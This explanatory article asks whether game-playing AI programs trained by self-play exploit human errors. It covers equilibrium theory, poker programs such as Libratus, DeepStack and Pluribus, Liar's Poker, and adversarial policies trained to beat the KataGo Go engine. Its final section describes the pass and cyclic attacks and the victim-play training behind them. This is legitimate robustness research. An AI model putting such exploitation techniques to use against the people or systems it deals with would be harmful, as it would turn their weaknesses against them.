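# When exploitative skill learned in games transfers to exploiting human opponents

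## What it means to exploit an opponent, and to transfer that skill to people

In game theory, exploiting an opponent means giving up the safest way of playing to profit from errors that opponent tends to make. For example, a poker player might notice that a rival folds too easily and start bluffing more. Computer programs now beat the strongest human players at chess, Go, poker and many other games, and most of the recent ones learned by playing against themselves or other programs. When such a program beats a person, it may have learned which errors people in particular make, or it may simply play well. It may also have learned tricks that work against one other program but make no difference against this person.

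A program's skill transfers to people when an advantage it learned against other programs persists against human players who took no part in the training. Deciding whether a result counts as transfer requires some terms, mostly from the mathematics of two-player games.

### Self-play and equilibrium

Self-play is training in which a program improves by playing against current or past copies of itself. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a recent and unusually simple example. Generals.io is an online war game in which each player sees only the map squares near their own territory and tries to capture the other's base. The current network played both sides in every training game, whereas many earlier projects trained against a pool of older copies and specialised opponents. The winner of each game received +1 and the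 loser −1, and training made moves more likely when they had led to better results than the network predicted. The researchers supplied no records of human games. Because random play almost never captures a distant base, they started with the bases a few squares apart and widened the gap in stages. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

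Whether practice against oneself prepares a player for a stranger depends on the kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, including any random choices, and a best response is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, giving each shape a one-third chance.

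Rock-paper-scissors also shows how self-play can go wrong. If one copy favours rock, the next learns to favour paper, the next scissors, and the next rock again. This pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is called non-transitivity, and a learner that trains only against its latest version can cycle forever. One remedy is to average the strategies from many rounds of training. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain that, for the main family of poker algorithms, the average strategy provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

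Reaching an equilibrium matters because of the minimax guarantee, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, the best average result a player can secure no matter what the other side does, and an equilibrium strategy secures it. If neither seat has an advantage, or the players swap seats, the value is zero, so an equilibrium player does not lose on average to any opponent, even one who has read the strategy in advance. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) call this perfect defence in *Student of Games*.

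Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that standard, as the amount a best-responding opponent can win from it beyond the value of the game. The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of zero. Always throwing rock has the highest possible exploitability, because an opponent who always throws paper wins every round.

The guarantee holds only on average, so an equilibrium player can lose individual games to anybody. Obscuro, a program for a chess variant in which players see only the squares their pieces can reach, occasionally loses its king on the third move to a queen it cannot see. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, argue that such losses are probably part of optimal play, because a player who never took the risk would lose more elsewhere. A more serious limit is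 that the guarantee applies only to an exact equilibrium. Self-play in a large game yields an approximation at best, and researchers can usually compute exploitability exactly only in small games. A program may therefore have a weakness that was never exposed in training or by human opponents.

### Where the guarantee stops

With three or more players, the guarantee fails even for a player who computes an equilibrium without error. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each compute a different equilibrium and take their own position in it, they will probably not be evenly spaced.

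The problem is worse in three-player poker. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) shows that, in a game with very few cards, one player can shift profit between the other two by changing how often to bluff, without leaving equilibrium. Two allied players can use this to pass profit to each other at the third's expense, even if the third makes no mistakes.

The guarantee also fails when the players share interests. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, show this with two small games. In the competitive game, a program that plans for the worst expects 3 points but gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score, and the program aims for a joint outcome worth 8, but both get 1 when the human errs. An opponent's unexpected mistake can only help a program that planned for the worst,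 while a partner's mistake can ruin the plan. Carroll and colleagues then tested the idea in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Programs trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a simulated human partner. With real people, the gap was smaller but in the same direction in most kitchens.

Conventions cause the same problem on a larger scale. As Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, a program that learned to negotiate by practicing only with itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English, and more computing power would not help.

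In such games a program needs some idea of what people actually do. An opponent model is a prediction of how a particular player or group will act, which a player uses to choose their own moves. It can be as simple as "she folds seven times in ten". A human-imitation model is a network trained on records of human play to predict the move a person would make. Carroll and colleagues built one from about 16 recorded games per kitchen, then trained a second program to do well alongside it. This second program generally worked better with real people than the self-play programs did.

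The same method applies to competition, where training a program against a fixed opponent aims for a best response to that opponent. An adversary is an agent trained only to beat or steer one fixed target, called the victim, and the minimax guarantee does not protect it against other opponents.

### One bet, worked through

A single poker bet can show the difference between playing well and exploiting an opponent. The poker professional Chris Ferguson and the mathematician Tom Ferguson solve the general case, and the numbers below are one example of it.

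The pot holds 100 chips. One player, the bettor, has the winning hand half the time and knows when. The other player, the caller, knows only the odds. The bettor may bet 100 or check. After a check, the stronger hand takes the pot, so the bettor wins nothing by checking a losing hand. After a bet, the caller may fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 100. If the caller calls, the stronger hand takes everything. We count only what the bettor gains or loses from this point on.

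The bettor should always bet a winning hand, which earns 100 if the caller folds and 200 if the caller calls. Bluffing, or betting a losing hand, earns 100 if the caller folds and loses 100 if the caller calls. How often should the bettor bluff, and how often should the caller call?

At equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing strategy. The caller calls half the time, because bluffing would be profitable if the caller folded more often and would lose money if the caller folded less often. Calling a bet risks 100 to win 200, so it breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. Winning hands make up half of all hands, so bluffs must make up a quarter of all hands, or half of the losing ones. Winning hands then earn 150 on average, and losing hands average zero whether they bet or not, so the bettor averages 75 overall.

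Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* gives the general rule that the caller folds with probability bet/(pot + bet), and the bettor bluffs with that probability multiplied by the odds of holding a winner. Both probabilities are one half here. If the bettor held a winner more than two thirds of the time, the caller should fold to every bet. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, published in *Management Science*, also recommends calling a possible bluff half the time when the bet equals the pot.

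Now let the caller be a person who does not know any of this. Write f for the share of bets to which the caller folds and b for the share of losing hands that the bettor bluffs. The bettor's average is

100 − 50f + b(100f − 50).

When b is one half, f cancels out and the answer is 75. Three bettors against three callers come out as follows.

| Bettor's plan | Caller folds half the time | Caller folds 70% of the time | Caller never folds |
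|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 75 | 65 | 100 |
| Bluffs half the losing hands (equilibrium) | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Bets every hand | 75 | 85 | 50 |

Betting every hand is the best response to the person who folds 70% of the time, and it earns 10 more than equilibrium play. Against the person who always calls, betting every hand earns only 50, while equilibrium play still earns 75. Always calling is the best response to someone who bets every hand, so that strategy's exploitability is 25, the difference between 75 and 50.

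Those two numbers determine how sure of the read a bettor has to be. Suppose a stranger is either the 70% folder or the one who never folds. Betting every hand beats equilibrium play only if the chance of facing the folder is above five in seven, about 71%. Gathering enough evidence also takes time. A caller who folds half the time on average will still fold to 17 or more of 25 bets about one time in twenty, and the 70% folder would average 17.5 folds. Real poker has far more situations than this game, and most of them seldom recur. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that, outside small games, existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human ability.

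In *Game Theory for Humans*, an MIT lecture for poker players, Hawrilenko recommends more marginal bluffs against people who fold too much and fewer against people who call too much, and tells players to "exploit at the margins". A bettor who bluffs three quarters of the losing hands would earn 80 from the opponent who folds 70% of the time and risk dropping to 62.5, which is half the gain and half the exposure of bluffing all of them. In Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*, the former professional Igor Kurganov says that adjusting to an opponent's mistake makes a player exploitable in turn. Safe exploitation methods try to limit this risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines them as methods that seek to profit from errors while still securing the value of the game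 on average.

The outcome in the bottom right-hand cell of the table also occurs with programs. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a poker program that learns to recognise flawed opponents and depart from equilibrium against them. It did better than equilibrium play against 8 of 12 test opponents, with the largest gain against a wildly aggressive one. But it did substantially worse than equilibrium play against an opponent that called too often, apparently because it kept bluffing even though that opponent rarely folded.

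### Three meanings of "exploiting people"

People use the word "exploit" for at least three different things, and the betting example has room for all of them.

Winning by sound play is different from exploiting an opponent. The equilibrium bettor wins 75 chips from every caller in the table because it has the better seat and plays it correctly. The person who folds 70% of the time is making a mistake that another bettor could exploit, but the equilibrium bettor wins nothing extra from it.

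Another is profiting from errors without looking for them. Ganzfried (2019), in *Mistakes in Games*, separates two ways of playing badly: taking an action that is bad in itself, and taking reasonable actions in the wrong proportions, which makes a player predictable. Ganzfried reserves the word "mistake" for a choice that no equilibrium includes. Folding too often is a fault of proportion. A bettor who checks a winning hand out of timidity makes a mistake, because the hand earns 100 when a bet would have averaged 150 against an equilibrium caller. Someone who checks one winner in five averages 70 a hand instead of 75, and the caller gains the difference without knowing that this person is timid. Equilibrium play therefore profits from mistakes but tends not to profit from faults of proportion. For example, an equilibrium player gains nothing from a habit found in rock-paper-scissors research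 mentioned by Scientific American, in which people who had just won were slightly more likely to repeat the winning throw.

The remaining sense is targeting predicted errors, which is exploitation as defined at the outset. The program bets every hand because its opponent model predicts that people (or this person) will fold too much. It earns 85 if the model is right and may earn 50 if it is wrong.

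A match result shows the first of these most directly, provided that the players alternate seats, the opponents' strength is known, and there are enough games to rule out luck. Obscuro meets this standard reasonably well. Zhang and Sandholm report that it won 97 of 100 games against players of assorted strength, then beat the top-ranked player 16–4, even though that player had a night to study the first ten games. In a balanced game, an equilibrium player can win on average only because the other side errs, so the score often combines sound play with profit the player did not seek. Separating the two requires calculating how much each of the human's decisions reduced the human's expected score against the program's fixed strategy. Obscuro's margin also grew as its opponents got weaker, which suggests that it profited from their errors, but the results don't show which errors were responsible.

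None of this is evidence of targeting. Obscuro, in Zhang and Sandholm's words, "does not know or attempt to model the opponent", and they accept that a program built to exploit weak players might do better against such players. It plays what it computes to be near equilibrium, whoever the opponent is. Brown and Sandholm wrote that the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker had all come from attempts to approximate an equilibrium, not from attempts to detect and exploit an opponent's weaknesses. We should therefore expect lopsided wins over humans even from programs that don't model them. Nor does winning show that a program's model of people is accurate, since a program with a badly wrong model can still beat them if it plays the rest of the game well enough.

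To show targeting, researchers have to show that a program earns more from the same opponents when it uses its predictions than when it does not. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) made this comparison in two very small poker games. Its program reads the record of earlier hands against the current opponent before it acts. When the researchers hid that record from the fully trained program, its winnings against flawed opponents fell by about half, so that share depended on reading the opponent. The program also kept its advantage against flawed opponents it had never met in training. But all of these opponents were programs with fixed habits that the researchers had written by hand, some of them modelled on familiar types of human player. Evidence of transfer would require the same comparison against people.

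## Poker bots trained by self-play that beat people without studying them

Between 2016 and 2019, three programs beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em. Libratus and DeepStack played against one person at a time, and Pluribus played at tables of six. Their designers gave them no records of human play and did not build them to look for people's mistakes. All three computed their strategies with versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, a kind of self-play in which a program keeps a running total of how much better each of its options would have done.

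### How regret produces a bluff

The program begins by playing both sides at random. After each practice hand, it reviews one player's decisions and calculates what every other available action would have earned. It can do this because it also controls the other player and can calculate how that player would have responded. The regret for an action is what the action would have earned, minus what the program's current mix of actions earned on average. The program adds this regret to a running total for that action in that situation. A situation consists of the player's own cards and everything both players can see. After the next hand, the program does the same for the other player, and it continues alternating between the two.

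The totals determine how the program plays next. The most common rule, according to Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, is regret matching, which picks each action in proportion to its positive regret:

probability of action a = max(R(a), 0) / (sum of max(R(b), 0) over all available actions b)

R(a) is the running total for action a. An action with a negative total gets a probability of zero, unless no total is positive, in which case the program picks at random.

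Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the first player always checks. The second player can then check or bet one more chip. After a check, the higher card wins the two chips. After a bet, the first player must call or fold.

A second player who holds the jack earns nothing by checking, because the jack always loses when the players compare cards. A bet wins the 2 chips in the pot if the first player folds and loses 1 chip if the first player calls. In the first round of training, the first player calls half of all bets, so betting earns 0.5 chips on average. The program bets only half the time in that round, so it earns 0.25 on average. The regret for betting is 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25, and the regret for checking is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Only betting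 has a positive total regret, so the program bets every jack in the second round.

The copy in the first seat has also learned from the random round. Calling with a queen or a king paid off then, so it now calls every time with either card, and each bet with the jack loses 1. The program's mix was all bets, so it also lost 1. The total for betting therefore stays the same, while the total for checking rises by 0 − (−1) = 1. The totals are now 0.25 for betting and 0.75 for checking, so the program bets a quarter of its jacks in the third round.

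The two copies keep adjusting to each other, but the average over all rounds approaches betting the jack one time in three, the equilibrium frequency given in the reference article *Kuhn poker*. At that rate, a first player holding the queen does equally well by calling or folding. Calling risks 1 chip to win 3, so it breaks even when one bet in four is a bluff, which is the proportion when the second player bets every king and a third of the jacks. If the program stopped bluffing, its copy would learn to fold the queen, and the regret for not betting the jack would start to rise again.

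This calculation doesn't include nerves, reputation or what a person would find convincing. Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus with Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same point about the full game in Crowe's account for The Robot Report: "Its strategies were computed from just the rules of the game."

With enough computing time, the method can come very close to perfect play. In 2015, Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta used a version of it to nearly solve two-player limit hold'em, where all bets have a fixed size. Bowling told Inside Science that a person could play the program 200 times an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without being able to tell it from a perfect player. He added that the program would not win every match against a human.

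### Libratus

Limit hold'em has about 10¹³ decision points. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has about 10¹⁶¹, so no program can work through them all even once. Libratus dealt with this in three stages.

It first solved a simplified copy of the game, which allowed only certain bet sizes and, in the last two of the four betting rounds, treated similar hands as identical. In the final round, this reduced 2.4 billion possible hands to 1.25 million groups. Brown and Sandholm call the result the blueprint strategy. By itself, it only roughly tied with the best earlier program.

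The next stage, subgame solving, took place during play. When a hand reached the third betting round, Libratus solved the rest of it again in much finer detail, and did so once more whenever the opponent bet an amount that the simplified game lacked. Earlier programs had done something similar by assuming that the opponent was following the blueprint. An opponent can take advantage of that assumption by playing differently. Libratus made it only once per hand, in the first of these calculations. After that, it looked for a strategy that would leave the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards the opponent held. In one small test game, the old shortcut raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the safer method lowered it to about 10. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.)

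Libratus also defended less against hands that the opponent could hold only after an earlier mistake. For example, a sensible player immediately folds a seven and a two of different suits, the worst starting hand. Libratus could let such a hand do slightly better later on, as long as playing it remained a mistake. A program that targeted weak players would instead prepare for the hands they should have folded.

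The last stage, the self-improver, did use data from human opponents. Each night, Libratus chose about three first-round bet sizes, based on how often the professionals as a group had used them and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint, and computed new equilibrium-style responses to them. It used the professionals' bets to find where its own strategy was coarse, and the repairs worked against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm write that, "to a first approximation", Libratus did not exploit its opponents. The exception was a second kind of repair, computed as if the opponent would use only the new bet size at that point. They describe it as riskier and "even exploitative", and Libratus used it only when the opponent chose that size most of the time.

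In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in two-player poker. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. Libratus beat all four individually and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands overall. Professionals consider a third of that margin sizeable. If the hands were independent, the chance of such a result between equal players would be about 0.0002. They were not quite independent, because both sides changed their play during the match, but a margin this large over so many hands leaves little doubt that Libratus played better.

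In this match, the humans were the ones who studied their opponent. According to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), the professionals went through the day's hands every night looking for weaknesses. After six days they were nearly even, and they decided to try re-raising on every hand. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* reports that they never found a consistent winning strategy. Some of Libratus's moves looked like bad poker. Nautilus describes it re-raising with weak cards, which Sandholm would have taught a child not to do but which turned out to help against bluffs.

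### DeepStack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program of the same name, built mainly at the University of Alberta. The program computes a new strategy every time it has to act, uses it for one action, and discards it, so it has no complete strategy to repair. Between actions it keeps only two sets of numbers: the probability that it would have reached this point with each hand it might hold, and a limit, for each hand the opponent might hold, on how much the opponent should be able to win with that hand. It looks only a few actions ahead, and a neural network estimates the value of what comes after. The researchers trained the network on millions of randomly generated poker situations that they had already solved.

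DeepStack keeps no estimate of what the opponent is likely to hold, and does not need the opponent's latest action to update its numbers. It computes its strategy during play, but the same situation always produces the same probabilities, so it did not adapt to its opponents.

In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack online. DeepStack won an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand, about two thirds of what a player would lose by folding every time. Using a statistical method that removes much of the luck of the deal, the researchers estimated the margin at 0.486, more than 20 standard errors from zero. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. It also beat the eleventh, but by too little to rule out luck.

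In two-player poker, DeepStack's margin was more than three times that of Libratus, but Financial Advisor reports that Bowling, who led the DeepStack project, conceded that Libratus had faced better players. Bowling also questioned whether people play their best after nearly a month of continuous poker. In the DeepStack study, two thirds of the players did not finish, and only the top three finishers received prizes, so some may not have tried very hard.

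Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against an opponent that knew the exact probability of each action DeepStack might take and picked the best immediate response. This opponent beat several leading older programs by more than 3 big blinds per hand, four times what a player loses by always folding, but it lost to DeepStack by more than 0.35 big blinds per hand. The test checks only for simple weaknesses, so it could have missed subtler ones.

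### Which human errors pay

Equilibrium play profits when opponents make outright mistakes, but usually not when they choose between reasonable actions in the wrong proportions. Kuhn poker has examples of both. When an equilibrium player bets, a person in the first seat who folds the king gives up 3 chips they were certain to win, and one who calls with the jack loses an extra chip every time. Always folding the queen, or always calling with it, does no worse on average than mixing the two in the equilibrium proportions.

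Professionals do not fold the best possible hand, but hold'em is large enough to have many less obvious ways to lose money. Brown and Sandholm note that in complex games it can be hard even to work out how to tie with an equilibrium player. Early in its training, Pluribus sometimes entered a hand by just matching the big blind. It gradually stopped doing this, except when it had already put in half that amount, because raising or folding did better. A person who enters this way from any other position probably loses a little to Pluribus each time, although the program has no record of who does it.

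The match reports give total winnings but do not break them down by type of error. DeepStack won by a larger margin against weaker players, as we would expect if a bot makes money from opponents' errors even when it doesn't study them, but the two studies differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

An earlier group of programs did target a known human weakness. Abou Risk and Szafron (2010), in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, report that the Alberta group's entries in two "Man-Machine" matches against professionals came from a modified game that paid a bonus for winning a hand. The bonus made the programs more aggressive, which works better against people because they tend to fold too often. One of these entries, Polaris, beat a team of professionals at limit hold'em in 2008. The adjustment was mild, aimed at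 people in general, and fixed before the matches. Abou Risk and Szafron do not give figures for how much more the programs won against humans because of it.

### Three players and a reckless raiser

With three or more players, equilibrium play loses its guarantee, and a person's error can even cost the equilibrium player money. Abou Risk and Szafron illustrate this with a coin game in which three players each put in one unit and secretly choose heads or tails. If all three match, they get their money back. If exactly two match, those two split the third player's unit. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random. But if two players always choose heads, the random player loses half a unit per round on average, and could avoid the loss by always choosing heads too.

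In the best-known poker example, as reported by Bloomberg News, Bowling seated two bots that used the lab's closest approximation to perfect play with a third that raised recklessly. The reckless bot lost a little, one of the good bots won a lot, and the other lost heavily. Because the two good bots used the same strategy, only luck or where they sat relative to the raiser could explain their different results. The news account gives neither the number of hands nor the seating, and Bowling does not seem to have published the experiment.

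The closest published experiment had a different outcome. Abou Risk and Szafron used regret minimisation to build several bots for three-player limit hold'em, and played 1.2 million hands with each combination of bots, rotating through every seating order. When two of these bots played against one that always raised, both made money. But when a single trained bot faced two opponents that ignored their cards, one that always raised and another that raised half the time, the results were mixed. Two of the trained bots lost 636 and 725 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than the 500 they would have lost by folding every hand. A cruder bot, which distinguished only between above-average and below-average hands, won 734 from the same pair.

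The trained bots' simplified view of the game may account for part of these losses. They were also not true equilibrium players, since regret minimisation has not been proven to converge to an equilibrium with three players. But they lost to two bad opponents despite being strong by ordinary standards. They finished first and second among their group's entries once the weakest bots had been eliminated.

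### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm responded to this problem by giving up on a guarantee and aiming only for Pluribus, their six-player program, to beat strong humans consistently. Pluribus first computed a base strategy, called the blueprint, through eight days of self-play, for about $144 in rented computing. During play it searched a limited distance ahead and assumed that each player might then follow the blueprint or one of three variants, which folded, called or raised more often. A strategy that did well against all four was harder to exploit. Pluribus did not adjust these four options to any opponent's habits.

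In the first experiment, Brown and Sandholm seated one copy of Pluribus with five professionals from a pool of 13, which included all four of Libratus's opponents. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the humans could track the other players' habits, including Pluribus's. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. One of them was Chris Ferguson, who co-wrote the bluffing analysis behind the earlier betting example. Pluribus won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Ferguson lost 25 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 20, so his loss could have been bad luck.

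These results are good evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents, but much weaker than the evidence for Libratus. The p-value in the first experiment was 0.028, from a test only of whether Pluribus was winning. A test that allowed for either side being better would roughly double it, to just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Pluribus may have done well without a guarantee partly because most players in six-player hold'em fold early, usually leaving two to compete for the pot. In Abou Risk and Szafron's three-player games, between 50% and 70% of hands were down to two players before the first shared cards were dealt.

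### Solly

In Liar's Poker, by contrast, every player stays in until the hand ends. Each player holds a secret set of digits, and players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all the hands combined, for example "four 2s". Each must either bid higher or challenge. If everyone else challenges, the bidder may raise the bid once more or have the digits counted. The count decides whether the bidder wins one unit from each opponent or pays one to each.

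Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained a program called Solly to play reduced versions of the game. Their self-play method, which is not regret minimisation, converges to an equilibrium with two players but is not guaranteed to with three. Solly played billions of practice hands and cannot adapt to an opponent during a game. Its human opponents came from a group of seven veteran players, several of them former traders at Salomon Brothers, the Wall Street bank where the game was famous in the 1980s.

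| Game | Opponent | Hands | Hands Solly won | Solly's winnings per 100 hands (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three digits each | Elite players | 100 | 48% | −$4 ± 10 |
| Two players, three digits each | Program trained to beat Solly | 1,000 | 44% | −$12 ± 3 |
| Two players, five digits each | Elite players | 100 | 55% | +$10 ± 10 |
| Three players, three digits each | Two elite players | 100 | 54% | +$17 ± 15 |

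Dewey and colleagues describe this as elite human play, but none of the three results against people is statistically distinguishable from an even match. In the three-player game, Solly gained 0.17 units per hand with a standard error of 0.15, and equal players would produce a difference at least that large by chance about 27% of the time. A program that truly won 55% of its hands would need to play roughly 800 hands to have a good chance of showing that edge. The results are consistent with Solly being as good as these players, noticeably better, or noticeably worse.

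The program in the second row is an adversary trained against a frozen copy of Solly. It won clearly, so Solly has a weakness that an opponent can learn to exploit. In the three-player game, similar adversaries gained about 0.25 units per round from two copies of Solly. The humans' result in the small two-player game is too uncertain to show whether they failed to find what the adversary found. They may have done as well as the adversary, or no better than breaking even.

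Dewey and colleagues also ran a preliminary test that shows how much seating can matter with three players. They put Solly at a table with two copies of o3, an OpenAI language model. The copy that played just before Solly gained 15 points per 100 rounds, the other lost 12, and Solly lost 3. Neither copy was trying to cooperate, but according to the researchers, o3 hardly ever bluffs, so each copy's bids gave away its hand to the other, and the copy in the better seat benefited.

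In all of these matches, people knew they were playing a program. But the researchers also worried about bots that play secretly for money online, and Brown and Sandholm withheld Libratus's code because people play the game commercially. Someone running such a bot would have more reason to target mistakes, since the average online player is weaker than a professional, and departing from equilibrium play can win more money from someone who folds too often. The matches against professionals don't show whether operators do this.

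## Programs trained to beat one Go engine, and why they lose to amateurs

Self-play only approximates perfect play in a game as large as Go, so even the best Go programs may have hidden weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports one such weakness, found by training an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than any person, but it lost to a member of the research team who was a novice at Go.

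### Robots that won by falling over

The idea came from experiments with simulated robots. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes three contests between humanoid figures that OpenAI researchers had trained by self-play: a penalty shootout, a sumo match, and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. Gleave and colleagues froze one trained player in each contest and trained a new opponent against it with the same learning algorithm. Training the opponent took less than 3% as many time steps as training the frozen player had.

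The new blockers and goalkeepers never learned to stand up. They flailed on the ground without touching their victims, yet reliably beat most of them. To find out why, the researchers gave the victims a fixed, false reading of their opponent's position. This made the victims play worse against normal opponents, as expected, but much better against the adversaries. The adversaries had been winning because seeing them made the victims move badly, not because they got in the way.

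A human runner would presumably go around a blocker lying on the ground, but these experiments had no human players. The victim programs also moved less well than people do, so a more capable program might not have had this kind of weakness. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### Training against a frozen copy of KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board then wins.

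KataGo's neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before choosing a move, KataGo uses the network to explore possible continuations. The amount of this search is given in visits, which are roughly the positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human at a little over 128 visits. The search decides what to explore next by giving each move a score:

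score = V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

V is the average estimated value of the positions explored after that move, and P is the probability the network gives the move. N is the number of positions explored from the current one, n is the number explored after the move, and α is a constant. The second term favours promising moves that the search has not explored much. On the opponent's turns, ordinary search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it looks for the opponent's best reply.

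Wang and colleagues changed this with a method they call victim-play. The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Its search treated its own turns as usual but chose KataGo's replies by sampling from the move probabilities given by KataGo's network.

For example, suppose a move sets a trap that any good player would escape, but KataGo's network plays the escape only 5% of the time. Ordinary search would reject the move because the best reply defeats it. The adversary's search looked for a best response to KataGo, so it would calculate that the trap works 95% of the time.

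The adversary could run positions through KataGo's network but had no access to the network's weights. It began with random play and a much smaller network, so it would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength. The researchers therefore started it against early, weak versions from KataGo's training and moved it to a stronger version each time it was winning more than half its games. After it could beat the final network, they gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move, and raised the win-rate threshold to three quarters.

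### The pass attack

The first adversary trained this way took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional.

This adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is far stronger. Two human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games don't allow this, so KataGo gets no points for those areas until it captures the stones. KataGo passes anyway, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by an average of 86.

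Wang and colleagues reject the explanation that KataGo misunderstood the rules and passed as a person would, because it had trained under these rules and the options that make it follow human customs were off. The weakness was still easy to overcome. The adversary, using its usual search, won only 15% of games once KataGo had 8 visits per move. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

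### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this fix in place. It found a different weakness, which involves rings of stones.

The adversary first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary builds a wall around the ring. For most of this time KataGo could escape, and the simplest way would be to capture the small group in the middle. Instead it plays elsewhere, often with its estimated chance of winning above 99%, until the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it. The team's Go expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might find the escape.

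David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network misjudges ring-shaped groups because it evaluates a group's safety by passing information from point to point along it. On a ring, the information may circle repeatedly, so that the network counts the same empty points several times and greatly overestimates the ring's safety. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play did little to correct the error.

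| KataGo's visits per move | Passing fix | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 83%. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Extra search helps KataGo, but when the researchers took five positions from games it had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

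The researchers estimate that training this adversary took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It does not seem to win by looking further ahead, since giving it more than 600 search visits per move did not improve its results. It falls behind in the early game by any normal standard and depends on the trap to win.

### The novice's games

Tony Wang, a lead author of the study and a Go novice, played two games against each adversary, one with each colour. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he beat the cyclic adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points, and the pass adversary by 314.5 and 253.5 points, on a board with 361 points.

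Four games by one person are weak evidence. If each game were an even match, Wang would still win all four one time in sixteen. Wang was also one of the researchers, and so was well placed to know how the attacks worked. The margins of victory are more convincing than the number of wins, especially against the pass adversary.

In a larger test, the team let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a novice's rank of about 17 kyu, well below an ordinary club player. Players of equal rank win about half their games against each other, so the adversary must have beaten some opponents. Some of its opponents were other bots, and it used the cyclic attack on them successfully, so the rank may overstate how well it played against people.

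The adversaries had a handicap in all of these games, because their search predicted the human's replies using KataGo's network without search. This could matter a good deal. The Go expert studied ten games that the cyclic adversary had lost to KataGo. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring but let it escape, partly because it expected KataGo to play without search. Its predictions of a human novice's moves were presumably much worse.

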